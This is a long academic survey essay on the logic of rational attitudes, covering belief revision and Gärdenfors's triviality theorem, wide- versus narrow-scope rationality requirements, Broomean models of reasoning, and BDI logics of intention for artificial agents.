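1. G is compatible with n, because the gardener may have done it. By preservation, G\*n still contains the cook's innocence, and by success it contains n. So G\*n contains "The gardener did it".
2. H is compatible with n too, because the cook may have done it. By the same reasoning, H\*n contains "The cook did it".
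3. By monotonicity, J\*n contains both conclusions.
4. Only one person did it, so J\*n is inconsistent. But n is consistent, so by the consistency postulate J\*n must be consistent as well.

The same argument works for any three mutually exclusive possibilities that are each compatible with the agent's initial beliefs. Two suspects would not be enough, since clearing both would leave nobody. The argument fails only for systems in which no agent ever has three such possibilities open, which is why people call the result a triviality theorem. In Lindström's more ordinary example, an agent learns that it is raining in Uppsala, or that it is snowing in Lund, or both, and then hears that at least one of these reports is false.

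### Why the clash went unnoticed

Each norm concerns how a single belief set changes given new information. Seeing the conflict requires comparing how three different belief sets change given the same information, which few people do when judging whether a norm sounds right.

The examples that make preservation attractive are also about plain facts, such as the rain and the bread. Lindström's example involves a conditional. Someone accepts that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still stand, and then learns that the tree has termites. This contradicts none of her factual beliefs, but she should probably give up the conditional. The detective is in the same position. In G she accepts "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did". On hearing that the gardener is innocent, she would drop it at once, probably without feeling that she had changed her mind about anything.

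An agent can also come to accept a conditional by giving up a belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a hotel guest stops believing that the man next door is deaf, and so comes to accept that practising the trumpet at midnight will keep the man awake.

The problem also doesn't arise with the arrow of ordinary logic. If the butler is guilty, "the butler is innocent → the gardener did it" and "the butler is innocent → the cook did it" are both true because their first half is false, so J can contain both. The problem comes from the stronger conditional, which commits the detective to a conclusion if she learns that the first half is true after all.

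### What to give up

Gärdenfors thought that either the Ramsey test or preservation had to be rejected. In *Variations on the Ramsey test* (1987), he tried altering the test and derived more triviality results. Ramsey's own wording covers only people in doubt about p. Returning to it would block the proof, because in J the detective has no doubt about the butler. But J would still contain both of her conditionals, and she should accept neither.

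Rott (1989), in *Conditionals and theory change*, attributes the conflict to vacuity, and argues that learning something compatible with one's beliefs involves more than adding it to them. On this view, when the detective in G hears that the gardener is innocent, she loses a conditional, so J does not contain all of G and the proof fails. This describes her well, but it also means that preservation must be restricted, presumably to factual sentences.

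Levi would keep preservation and take conditionals out of belief sets. He holds that conditionals are neither true nor false, so an agent can use the Ramsey test to decide when to accept one without adding it to its beliefs. Leitgeb's *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* develops an option of this kind, in which conditionals only license inferences and don't describe anything, and constructs models to show that it works. However, conditionals inside other conditionals become hard to interpret. Lindström objects that Levi's version has no method for evaluating sentences such as "If the light comes on when you press the switch, the wiring is sound".

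In Lindström's own solution, conditionals are still true or false, but the same sentence can express different propositions in different belief states. Someone who knows only that Bizet was French can truly say "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French", while someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can truly say that if they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian. Preservation then applies to propositions, so the detective may keep the proposition she accepted in G even though the sentence that expressed it now expresses another. Lindström proves that such a system can satisfy all the postulates together with the Ramsey test. The system also handles nested conditionals. One odd consequence is that two detectives who assert "the gardener did" and "the cook did" on the same supposition need not contradict each other.

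On all three replies, the detective should keep her facts and drop her old conditional, but the replies differ on what a conditional is. The informal norm left open whether "as little as you can" covered conditionals, and Gärdenfors settled the question by accident when he allowed them into belief sets in the formal version.

### Revision and update

A fourth reply distinguishes revision, in which an agent learns more about an unchanged world, from update, in which she learns that the world has changed. Suppose she knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells her that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells her that a book has just been put there, she shouldn't conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along.

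At first she considers two worlds possible, one with only a book and one with only a magazine. Revision by "there is a book" eliminates the second. Update instead changes each world separately, so the first stays as it is and the second becomes a world with both. She then gives up "not both", although the news was compatible with it, so update violates preservation. But update is monotonic. Someone with more beliefs starts with fewer possible worlds, and since update changes each one separately, she also ends with fewer. A Ramsey test based on update therefore avoids Gärdenfors's theorem.

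But a test based on update suits a different conditional, one about what would follow from a change in the world, such as "If someone put a book there, there might be two things on the table". The detective wants to know who did it if the butler didn't, and the past won't change. Bonanno's *Supposing versus learning* draws another distinction, between learning that something is so and merely supposing it, and shows that AGM can be read as a theory of supposing.

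In later work the agent usually has a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility as well as a set of beliefs. *A Conditional Perspective for Iterated Belief Contraction* (2019) defines an agent as accepting "if p then q" when every world with p but not q is less plausible than some world with both. The conditionals she accepts then depend on the ranking, which she can change without giving up any factual beliefs. How the ranking should change is still in dispute. *Revision by Conditionals* (2020) calls three decades of work on revision and conditionals "substantial, if inconclusive", and according to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in July 2026, there is no known AGM-style operation that people generally accept as adequate for conditionals.

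### Machine-checked postulates

*Belief Revision Theory* (Fouillard, Taha and colleagues, 2021) formalises the 1985 AGM paper in the proof assistant Isabelle. It takes the eight revision postulates as assumptions and proves that the Levi identity turns any contraction that meets the AGM requirements into a revision that meets the postulates. It also proves the converse, using William Harper's identity, which defines G ÷ p as the sentences common to G and G\*¬p.

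The work shows which theorems depend on which features of the underlying logic. For example, some need compactness, the property that whatever follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them. Fouillard and colleagues also had to state the assumption that when an agent ranks the possible results of a contraction, at least one is always best. They note in a French comment in the code that the literature isn't clear on this point. The usual definition guarantees a best result indirectly, by requiring that the agent always select something. *ZX-Calculus* (2026) instead derives all eight postulates as theorems in a calculus with dependent types.

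Checking the proofs in Isabelle could not have exposed Gärdenfors's clash, because the files contain no Ramsey test. The files do include a contraction postulate called recovery, by which removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the removal. Suppose I read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, find out that the book is a novel, and stop believing that she had any children. If I then learn from a good source that she had a child, recovery requires me to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Examples like this make the postulate doubtful, even though the proofs that use it are correct.

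### Diagnosing pilots

The same group used belief revision to look for faults in human reasoning. In *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues modelled the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The aircraft had stalled (its wings had lost lift), and the stall alarm rang more than 75 times. The correct response is to push the control stick forward, but the pilots mostly pulled it back, which is the response to flying too fast.

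The model covers four moments of the flight. It lists what the pilots could observe, what they did, and seven rules they would have known, such as "if the stall alarm sounds, the aircraft is stalling". These sentences are jointly inconsistent, since a pilot who believed all of them would have acted differently. A program finds every minimal set of sentences whose removal restores consistency, and each set is a hypothesis about what the pilot ignored. The program may discard an observation, contrary to the success postulate, but never the action, because the pilot certainly did it.

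The program produced 903 scenarios. In one, the pilot at first disregards the alarm and the rule that vibration indicates a stall, so he believes he is flying too fast. When the alarm returns at the fourth step, he disregards the rule connecting it with a stall. This matches the three factors in the official accident report: he may have associated the vibration with high speed, paid selective attention, and taken the flight director's instructions as confirmation that the alarm was irrelevant. Other scenarios were absurd, such as one where a professional pilot forgets every rule for recognising either condition. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group built the model from the same report and picked the matching scenarios by hand. They had not yet asked aviation experts to judge the rest.

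A single search also can't show whether a pilot ignored an observation because he preferred a conflicting one or because he never noticed it. Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues (2023), in *An incremental diagnosis algorithm of human erroneous decision making*, therefore restore consistency in four stages, adding first the observations, then the action, then the assumption that things stay as they were, and finally the action's effects. The last two stages use the distinction between revision and update to identify memory lapses. In the 1992 crash of Air Inter flight 148, for instance, the crew lost track of which autopilot mode they had set.

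More recent work by members of the group replaces AGM revision with graded uncertainty. Porcher, Boulanger and Sabouret (2026), in *Un modèle logique combinant la théorie de Dempster-Shafer*, want to warn doctors in real time when they fixate on one diagnosis. They need graded uncertainty because medical rules such as "flu causes fever" have too many exceptions for an agent simply to believe or reject them. They tried the method on two medical cases, including one in which a doctor treats a patient for COVID despite a negative test and a scan that points to pneumonia.

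## Taking the means to one's ends: what a requirement ranges over

Someone who fails to take the means to his ends can adopt the means, abandon the end or change his mind about what the end requires. The norm is usually stated as "If you intend an end and believe a means necessary for it, you ought to intend the means." This wording doesn't settle whether all three responses are acceptable, because "ought" may apply to the last clause alone or to the whole conditional.

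Let e be the end and m the means, and let n be the sentence "I will achieve e only if I now intend m". This wording already allows for the doctoral student who need not act yet, and for side effects that an agent foresees without intending. The two readings are then:

- **Narrow scope:** (Ie ∧ Bn) → O(Im)
- **Wide scope:** O((Ie ∧ Bn) → Im)

On the narrow reading, anyone who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it ought to intend that means. On the wide reading, one ought only to avoid having that intention and belief without intending the means.

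### What the narrow reading permits

Suppose a man intends to be rich tonight and believes that he will be rich tonight only if he intends to rob a bank. Then Ie and Bn are both true of him, and O(Im) follows from the narrow norm by modus ponens, so he ought to intend to rob the bank. The derivation doesn't depend on whether his end is good. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because anyone could create an obligation to do anything just by intending something they think requires it.

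A defender of the narrow reading may reply that O means only "rationality requires", and that rationality can require things of a robber that he ought not to do. But Way argues in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* that the narrow reading fails even on this interpretation. If the end is obviously crazy, or the belief comes from wishful thinking, then intending the means is one more irrational attitude. And if the man comes to his senses and drops the end, it is implausible that he has thereby violated a requirement of rationality.

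Another defence weakens "ought" to "has a reason". Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* tests this on someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster, believes she must stand in line to do so, and does not intend to stand in line. She could have some reason to stand in line even if she ought not to be at the fair at all. But people constantly and properly fail to do things they have some reason to do, so the weakened norm no longer explains why she is definitely making a mistake.

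The narrow norm also faces a purely formal difficulty. Suppose the man also intends to stay out of prison, and believes that he will do so only if he intends not to rob the bank. The narrow norm now yields both O(Im) and O(I¬m), which K and necessitation combine into O(Im ∧ I¬m). But surely there is also a norm against conflicting intentions, so O¬(Im ∧ I¬m). Axiom D rules out having both results. In standard deontic logic, then, the narrow norm contradicts the norm of consistent intentions whenever someone has two ends that he thinks require incompatible means, as most people fairly often do. The wide norm implies only that he ought not to have this whole set of intentions and beliefs, and he can comply by giving up one of his ends.

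### Detachment

A model with two worlds shows that the wide reading blocks the step to robbery. At w1 the man intends to be rich tonight, believes robbery necessary and doesn't intend to rob. At w2 he intends neither to be rich tonight nor to rob. The only arrows lead from w1 to w2 and from w2 to itself. The conditional (Ie ∧ Bn) → Im is true at w2 because Ie is false there, so the wide norm holds at w1. But Im is also false at w2, so O(Im) is false at w1.

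The missing step is factual detachment, the rule that lets us infer Oq from O(p → q) and p. People seem to use it all the time, as when they reason that you ought to apologise if you were rude, that you were rude, and so that you ought to apologise. But adding the rule to standard deontic logic brings back Mally's collapse. Since p → p is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → p). If p is true, factual detachment then gives Op, so every fact ought to be the case, and D then rules out unfulfilled obligations.

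K supplies a different rule, deontic detachment, which derives Oq from O(p → q) and Op. It yields O(Im) only if the man *ought* to have his intention and his belief. That seems right. If a swimmer ought to intend to save a drowning child, and ought to believe that this requires intending to dive in, she ought to intend to dive in.

The wide reading gives less protection to people who cannot change their minds. Many logics of "ought" include the axiom □p → Op, where □ means "unavoidably", because the ideal worlds are chosen from the possible ones. If the man can drop neither his intention nor his belief, this axiom gives O(Ie ∧ Bn), and deontic detachment then gives O(Im). Wide-scope writers could reject the axiom, but only by changing the usual possible-worlds reading of O. According to *The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's book of the same title, he argues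 more generally that a version of the detachment problem affects wide-scope requirements too.

### Broome's requirements and the meaning of O

John Broome's *Normative requirements* (1999) makes the case for wide scope and argues that philosophers had confused requirements of this kind with reasons. On Broome's view, the man's intention and belief give him no reason to rob. The requirement covers the combination of that intention, that belief and the intention to rob, and he can satisfy or violate it as a whole.

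Broome later stated some of the requirements more exactly. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), Broome says rationality requires of a person that, if she believes p, believes that if p then q, and cares whether q, then she believes q. The clause about caring answers Harman's complaint about blue socks and flying pigs. For intentions, Broome adds a clause to the instrumental requirement in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, and observes that the formula then need not mention that m is a means to e.

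The operator is now "rationality requires" instead of "ought". Broome had earlier used "ought", as most people do, and changed the practice because it took for granted that we ought to be rational. Catholicism requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays, but it is a further question whether anyone has a reason to. Broome distinguishes three answers for rationality:

- **Strong:** if rationality requires something of you, that fact makes it the case that you ought to do it.
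- **Medium:** that fact is a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it.
- **Weak:** there is some reason to do it, which may be a different fact.

Broome is inclined to believe the medium answer but finds no satisfactory argument even for the weak one, and so remains agnostic.

Kolodny thinks that no such argument exists. Way explains that we can support at most a general disposition to be coherent with arguments such as that coherence helps people get what they ought to get, or that nobody could have intentions without being disposed to take the means to them. A disposition can be worth having even if there is no reason to exercise it on a particular occasion. Way accepts that this objection defeats the version of the wide norm in which O means "ought", but still holds that the fault lies in the combination of attitudes.

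Perhaps the narrow and wide formulas are both right, for different meanings of O. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* explores this possibility with a poisoner who wants to kill a woman and would need cyanide to do it. The narrow conditional would then describe what is *correct* by the standards of instrumental rationality, and it would be a mistake to treat this correctness as a directive to give her the cyanide.

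Sanskrit philosophers discussed a similar case. A Vedic injunction prescribes the Śyena sacrifice for anyone who wants to harm an enemy, though other Vedic rules forbid violence. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, formalises the theory of Maṇḍana, who reduced obligations and prohibitions to statements that an action is an instrument for some end. On that theory the injunction can be true without obliging anyone to perform the sacrifice, because it means only that the sacrifice is an instrument for harming an enemy.

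### Are all ways of complying equal?

Harry Gensler's *Formal Ethics* (1996) builds a logic on four axioms: practise what you preach, evaluate similar cases similarly, be consistent, and take the necessary means to your ends. Gensler avoids "if-then" versions because they can lead to absurd or contradictory results, and prefers the form "don't combine". In the notation used here, the norm about means becomes O¬(Ie ∧ Bn ∧ ¬Im). This is the wide-scope formula, because p → q abbreviates ¬(p ∧ ¬q). The "if-then" in the wide-scope norm is therefore only notation and has no built-in direction from the end to the means.

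Gensler also underlines the parts of a sentence that are imperatives. In "If you smoke, you ought to use an ashtray", smoking is a circumstance and only using the ashtray is commanded. This difference is hard to express by changing where O goes.

Critics of the wide reading object to its lack of direction. They usually argue from enkrasia, the norm that one should intend to do what one believes one ought to do. For an action a, the narrow reading of this norm is B(Oa) → O(Ia), and the wide reading is O(B(Oa) → Ia). The narrow reading has the familiar defect that a fanatic who believes he ought to burn down a library would be required to intend to burn it down. The wide reading lets him drop the belief instead.

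Suppose someone believes that she ought to visit her aunt but doesn't intend to go. She can satisfy the wide norm either by deciding to go or by ceasing to believe that she ought to. Mark Schroeder objects that giving up the belief *because* she isn't going to act on it is rationalisation, which is a vice, and that the wide norm treats it as just as good as following her conscience.

Way replies that satisfying the norm was never meant to be enough for rationality. We also need basing principles about what counts as a good basis for forming or dropping an attitude. For example, believing that she ought to visit is a good basis for intending to visit, but predicting that she won't go is a bad basis for denying that she ought to.

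Schroeder anticipated this type of reply and thought it would bring back the narrow norm, because if another rule forbids her to change her belief, she can comply only by intending the visit. But Way's principle only forbids her to change it on a bad basis, so she may still change it on learning that her aunt is away.

In Kolodny's version of the objection, if rationality left her free to resolve the conflict in either direction, she should be able to reason in either direction from the attitudes that conflict. She can form an intention to go by reasoning from her belief that she ought to go. But she can't give up the belief by reasoning from her lack of an intention, because reasoning has to start from an attitude and a lack of intention isn't one. She could reason from the belief that she lacks the intention, but that is a further attitude, which she may not have.

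Way answers that this demands too much. She may *know* that she ought to visit her aunt, and someone who knows something may have no rational way to stop believing it. The combination can be at fault even when one part of it is beyond criticism. Way concedes that in such a case she may really be required to form the intention, but this doesn't support a narrow norm that also covers fanatics.

Kolodny also holds that requirements should specify how to proceed, which a ban on a combination of attitudes does not do. One could say that a person whose attitudes conflict must either form the intention on the basis of her belief or drop the belief on the basis of her lack of an intention. The second option is impossible if nobody can reason from the absence of an attitude. Way prefers to say only that the person must form the intention or drop the belief, on whatever basis, since she could rationally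 decide to visit because she likes her aunt's company.

These replies seem to me to succeed, but they leave a problem for the formal specification. The language of B, I and O has no symbol for "on the basis of", so the formula cannot distinguish a person who follows her conscience from one who rationalises. It cannot even distinguish either from the man in Kolodny's example, whose inconsistent beliefs disappear when lightning strikes him.

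The scope of a requirement is also difficult to settle by looking at who is rational, because a person violates both the narrow norm and the wide one exactly when she has the intention and the belief but lacks the further intention. Fink's *The Property of Rationality* attributes to Broome the general thesis that changing the scope of a requirement makes no difference to whether someone is fully rational, and argues against it. Part of the difficulty is that "rationality requires" has two senses, which Broome (2007) separates in *Requirements*. It may mean that something is necessary for having the property of being rational, or that rationality, considered as a source of rules like the law, contains a rule demanding it.

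### A logic for enkrasia

Klein and Marra (2020), in *From Oughts to Goals*, leave the question of scope open and ask which believed oughts can become goals. They restrict enkrasia to believed oughts that are normative and that the agent regards as hers to fulfil. "I ought to have heard from the landing module by now" expresses an expectation, which nobody plans to bring about. "I ought to be punished" may be true even if it isn't my job to arrange the punishment.

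Even with these restrictions, enkrasia can conflict with the consistency of plans. Suppose I believe that I ought to repay Ann ten euros, and also that I ought to go to the cinema with Barbara, as I promised. I can't afford both. If every belief about what I ought to do produced a goal, I would have two goals that I believe I can't achieve together. One could deny that genuine oughts ever conflict, as Broome does, but Klein and Marra prefer to weaken enkrasia.

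Their logic has three operators. In words instead of their symbols, Basic p means that p is one of the believed oughts from which the agent starts, Goal p means that p is a goal in her plan, and Derived p means that p is necessary for achieving all her goals. A model is a branching tree of the futures she considers possible, together with a ranking of her basic oughts. Her goals are the highest-ranked set of basic oughts that some future satisfies together, and to which no other basic ought can be added. Derived p is true if p holds in every future that achieves all her goals. Three axioms connect the operators:

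| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Goal p → Basic p | Every goal comes from a basic ought |
| Goal p → Derived p | Whatever is a goal is also necessary for achieving her goals |
| (Basic p ∧ ¬Goal p) → Derived ¬p | A basic ought fails to become a goal only if her goals rule it out |

If repaying Ann ranks higher, it becomes a goal and going to the cinema doesn't. Since I can repay her only by staying away from the cinema, I have a derived ought to stay away. This isn't a goal, and the difference shows up when my information changes. If my car breaks down, I keep the goal of repaying Ann and take the bus to her house. If I find some extra money at home, the derived ought to avoid the cinema disappears, and going there with Barbara becomes a second goal.

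The same distinction handles a puzzle due to Alf Ross. Standard deontic logic implies that if I ought to post a letter, I ought to post it or burn it, which sounds like permission to burn it. In Klein and Marra's logic, "post it or burn it" is only a derived ought, a necessary condition of posting the letter, so it can't become a goal.

In this logic too, if the robber believes that he ought to be rich tonight, makes it a goal and thinks robbery unavoidable, then "Derived: rob the bank" follows. This conclusion made the narrow norm objectionable, but here it means only that his plan requires a robbery. It becomes objectionable again if one reads "derived ought" as an ordinary ought, as the name rather encourages one to do. The logic also implies a derived ought for anything the agent considers unavoidable. If I believe I can't repay Ann, I have a derived ought not to repay her.

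Another limitation is that the ranking compares sets of oughts by the most important ought on which they differ, so my debt to Ann outweighs any number of lower-ranked promises. Klein and Marra note that other ways of selecting among the largest achievable sets would satisfy the same axioms.

### Can reasoning make an agent coherent?

A requirement can be correct even if nobody knows how to reach the state it describes. Broome describes reasoning as a conscious, rule-governed process in which some of a person's attitudes cause them to acquire another. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) formalized this account in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* to find out which requirements such a process can satisfy.

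The model represents a mental state as a content together with a type of attitude, such as (I swim, intention) or (it rains, belief). Preference takes two contents, since one prefers one thing *to* another. A person's constitution is the set of all her mental states, and a requirement is the set of constitutions that satisfy it. A reasoning rule consists of some premise states and one conclusion state. If a person has all the premise states, the rule adds the conclusion state to her constitution. She applies her rules until they add nothing new.

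Following Broome, the rules never remove an attitude and never start from the absence of one. Most of the results follow from these two restrictions.

| Type of requirement | What it demands | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closedness | If she has certain attitudes, she has a particular further one | Means-end coherence, enkrasia, transitive preferences | Yes |
| Consistency | She does not have all of certain attitudes together | Not intending two incompatible options | No |
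| Completeness | She has at least one of certain attitudes | Preferring x to y, preferring y to x, or being indifferent | Usually only at the risk of inconsistency |

For closedness, the proof gives her one rule for each closedness requirement of whatever theory of rationality she accepts. These rules cannot make consistent attitudes inconsistent, because attitudes count as consistent if they belong to some fully rational constitution, and that constitution already contains everything the rules could add. The proof needs a very large stock of rules, but Dietrich and colleagues point out that a smaller, more realistic stock can achieve the same result in more steps.

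Reasoning can therefore achieve means-end coherence, but only in one direction. The wide norm permits the robber to give up his end, but in this model his reasoning can only add the intention to rob, because rules cannot remove attitudes. The asymmetry Kolodny noticed remains, but it is a fact about reasoning rather than about the requirement.

Reasoning alone cannot make an inconsistent person consistent. Suppose someone has all the attitudes that a consistency requirement forbids her to combine. Reasoning removes none of them, so she still has them all afterwards. She can, however, avoid becoming inconsistent in the first place by reasoning well.

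Completeness fails for a less obvious reason. Suppose an agent has no attitude about whether x is better than y. She could adopt a rule of always preferring x to y, but if she already prefers y to z and z to x, the new preference completes a cycle. A rule of preferring y to x, or of being indifferent between them, would create an inconsistency with other existing preferences. In general, rules that preserve consistency cannot achieve a completeness requirement if each attitude that would satisfy it could conflict with attitudes that are otherwise consistent.

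Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay, raises the same difficulty in a practical form. It prefers either bale to starving and is indifferent between them, so it ought to intend to go to one or the other. Broome's solution is that the ass may have a rule for going left and a rule for going right, and is free to choose which to apply. But nothing in the model stops it from applying both, and reasoning could not then remove the surplus intention. (As Dietrich and colleagues write the example, the ass is indifferent between left and right but not, strictly, between right and left, so their requirement doesn't yet apply to it. One use of a symmetry rule fixes this.)

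Dietrich and colleagues suggest several ways reasoning could still help. A person might reason herself out of the grounds for an attitude, and the attitude might then fade. An old belief might lapse once she has formed a conflicting one, or a conscious belief might displace an unconscious one. All of these rely on processes she doesn't control. She can reason to the belief that she ought to drop an intention, but this adds a belief about her attitudes without removing the intention.

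How much this matters depends on whether Broome is right about reasoning. Dietrich and colleagues note that the result about consistency no longer holds if people can consciously do something like AGM contraction, which removes beliefs by rule. The result about completeness may matter more in practice, because economists usually assume complete preferences, including in expected utility theory. When people choose differently between the same two options in different settings, behavioural economists often attribute the difference to faulty reasoning. If those people never had a preference between the options, and no reasoning could have given them one, it is hard to say what error they made.

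Later papers extend the approach. *Beyond Belief* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020) and *Abstract rationality* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2022) generalise consistency, completeness and closedness from beliefs to attitudes of all kinds, and relate these three properties to standard requirements such as transitive preferences. *Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras 2022) treats choices between rival conclusions, like the one the ass faces, as part of reasoning.

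They also distinguish reasoning *in* attitudes, which forms them, from reasoning *about* attitudes, which discovers them. A logic with operators such as B and I suits reasoning about attitudes. From the premise that the robber is coherent, an observer can derive that he intends to rob the bank, but the robber doesn't form his intention through this derivation. An earlier version, *Reasoning in versus about attitudes*, explains that belief is a special case because people who reason from beliefs to beliefs can follow the logical relations between the contents. The contents of the robber's attitudes, "I will be rich tonight" and "I will be rich tonight only if I rob the bank", together entail "I will rob the bank", but logic doesn't determine whether he should end up predicting this or intending it.

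## Logics of belief, desire and intention for artificial agents

An observer who knows that the robber is coherent can derive that he intends to rob the bank, but not that he will still intend to tomorrow. That depends on how long he keeps his intentions and what would make him give one up. The philosopher Michael Bratman made these questions central to *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and computer scientists soon tried to turn the answers into specifications for artificial agents. The resulting systems are called BDI logics, after belief, desire and intention.

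### Bratman's norms on intention

Bratman thought that agents need intentions because they have little time to deliberate. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the example of someone who intends to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow. Once he has decided to drive, it no longer makes sense for him to study train timetables. An intention controls what he does, whereas a desire only influences it. An intention also resists reconsideration and rules out conflicting options. He gives up the intention if he achieves it, comes to believe it impossible, or abandons a further intention that it served.

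Three of Bratman's norms have caused most of the difficulty for logicians:

- An agent should not intend what she believes impossible.
- She need not believe that she will succeed.
- She need not intend the side effects she foresees.

According to the asymmetry thesis, it is irrational to intend to return a library book today while believing that you won't, but not to intend it while having no opinion about whether you will. In symbols, Ip → ¬B¬p should hold, but Ip → Bp should not. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) give a slightly more demanding version, in which someone who intends something believes that she will succeed under normal circumstances.

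The usual example of the third norm is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. If the filling turns out to be painless, she still gets everything she intended.

### Intention as a persistent goal

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, goals, action and time. Meyer and colleagues remark that this was a surprising choice, because Bratman had argued that intention can't be reduced to other attitudes. In Cohen and Levesque's models, each possible world is a single sequence of events. Beliefs obey axioms K, D, 4 and 5, and goals obey K and D. A further condition, called realism, requires every world compatible with an agent's goals to be compatible with her beliefs.

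The definition has several stages:

1. **Achievement goal:** she believes that p is false now, and p comes true later in every world compatible with her goals.
2. **Persistent goal:** she has p as an achievement goal, and will not drop it before she believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.
3. **Intention to act:** she has the persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that she was about to do it.
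4. **Intention that p be true:** she has the persistent goal of having brought p about by some sequence of actions. Just beforehand, she must have believed that she was about to bring p about somehow, and her goals must not have ruled out doing it in this way.

An agent must believe that its achievement goal is currently false, so the definition covers intentions to change things but not intentions to keep them as they are. The clauses about prior belief exclude accidents. In Chisholm's example, a man driving to kill his uncle is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man has killed his uncle, but not in the way he intended.

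Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to drop a persistent goal when some further condition holds. Meyer and colleagues explain why with the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. If another student then opens the door, the goal of climbing the wall is neither achieved nor impossible, but pursuing it would be silly. The logic leaves the further condition unspecified, so whoever uses the definition must decide what counts as a good reason to give up.

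### The chancellor on Everest

Munindar Singh published a critique of this theory in 1992. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005) sets out the critique and tries to answer it. Singh begins with a theorem that Cohen and Levesque proved. If an agent has p as a persistent goal, is never wrong when she believes p, and will not come to believe that p is impossible before she drops the goal, then p eventually comes true.

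Singh let p be the proposition that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh could easily have p as a persistent goal, never believe it is hopeless, and never mistakenly believe that Kohl is up there.

1. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody pursues a goal for ever, so Singh eventually drops this one.
2. By the definition of a persistent goal, he must first believe either that Kohl is on the summit or that Kohl never will be.
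3. He never believes the second, so at some point he believes the first.
4. He is never wrong about this, so Kohl is on the summit.

Neither man has to do anything. The first step assumes, as an axiom, what looks like a harmless norm against pointless persistence. This axiom excludes every model in which someone keeps hoping in vain, and those models are the countermodels to the theorem.

Singh found two other problems. First, an agent can't intend the same action twice in a row. The definition requires an agent to believe that it hasn't done the action it intends, but a woodcutter who has just intentionally swung his axe believes that he has. Second, an agent can't have two intentions at once unless it knows in advance how it will interleave their steps. Few real agents plan in such detail, and in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh calls for a theory of commitment that takes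 account of their limits.

In Creel's repair, an intention to act includes an expected outcome. The woodcutter can then intend a second swing because he expects it to make a deeper cut, and a farmer can intend to plant alfalfa again because he wants a new crop. Creel also distinguishes weak from strong intention. An agent weakly intends whatever she is committed to bringing about herself, with or without a plan. She strongly intends it if she also believes that what she is about to do will achieve it. An agent can have several weak intentions and work out the order of the steps as she goes.

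In a 2007 paper with the same title as the thesis, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger add an assumption against endless procrastination to deal with Kohl. Under this assumption, an agent who has a persistent goal must eventually form a strong intention to achieve it, unless the agent comes to believe the goal impossible before dropping it. The thesis drops the old assumption that nobody pursues a goal forever. In the paper, they say only that they "also" adopt the new one. If the old one stays, the four steps above still hold.

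The repair seems only partly successful, even without the old assumption. Singh now has to act. He must eventually believe that something he is about to do will put Kohl on the summit, and if he is never wrong about such things, Kohl gets there. But it is odd that refusing to give up hope should guarantee that an agent will have a plan. Strong intention also violates Bratman's second norm, because it requires the agent to believe that she will succeed.

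### Rao and Georgeff's branching time

Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) follows Bratman more closely by giving belief, goals and intention separate operators, none defined in terms of the others. Each possible world is now a tree with one past and many futures. The branches within a tree represent the agent's choices, and the separate trees represent her ignorance. If a decision tree were translated into this model, the branches at a chance node would become separate worlds, while the branches at a decision node would stay within one world.

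The operator *optional* means that something happens on at least one path into the future, and *inevitable* means that it happens on all of them. The logic also labels each event as a success or a failure, because a failed bank robbery leaves the world in a different state from a successful one or no attempt at all. One axiom requires an agent who intends a simple action to attempt it, but not to succeed.

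The agent's options narrow from beliefs to goals to intentions. For every tree compatible with her beliefs, there must be one compatible with her goals that contains only some of the same branches. For every tree compatible with her goals, there must be one compatible with her intentions, which may have even fewer branches. Rao and Georgeff call the relation between beliefs and goals *strong realism*.

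Unlike Cohen and Levesque, they treat commitment separately and describe three policies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until she believes that she has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops it if she no longer believes it is an option, and an open-minded agent drops it if it is no longer among her goals.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent whose beliefs are true will inevitably achieve what she intends, because one of their axioms says that every intention eventually ends. They note that the proof does not use the axiom linking intention to action, so the result holds even if the agent never acts on her intentions. They therefore prove another theorem, about a single-minded agent who performs only actions she intends and who, after each one, still believes what she expected to believe about her prospects. These conditions reasonably describe someone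 carrying out a plan in a world without surprises.

Worse, the axiom that every intention comes to an end, taken literally, contradicts another part of Rao and Georgeff's system, which they don't mention. They also adopt necessitation for intentions, so at every moment the agent intends every theorem of logic, including "it is raining or it is not". But the first axiom requires the agent to stop intending this at some point, so the system is inconsistent. They suggest that one could restrict that axiom to intentions to act, so that people can intend to keep things as they are, and this would also remove the contradiction. Every proof in the paper could pass a proof checker despite the inconsistency, but anyone who tried to build a model of all the axioms together would soon have found it.

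### Side effects and the asymmetry thesis

Cohen and Levesque's realism satisfies both halves of the asymmetry thesis, at least for goals. Every world compatible with the patient's goals is compatible with her beliefs, so she can't have a goal that she believes will never come about. But her beliefs may also allow worlds in which the dentist is ill, so she needn't believe that she will get her filling.

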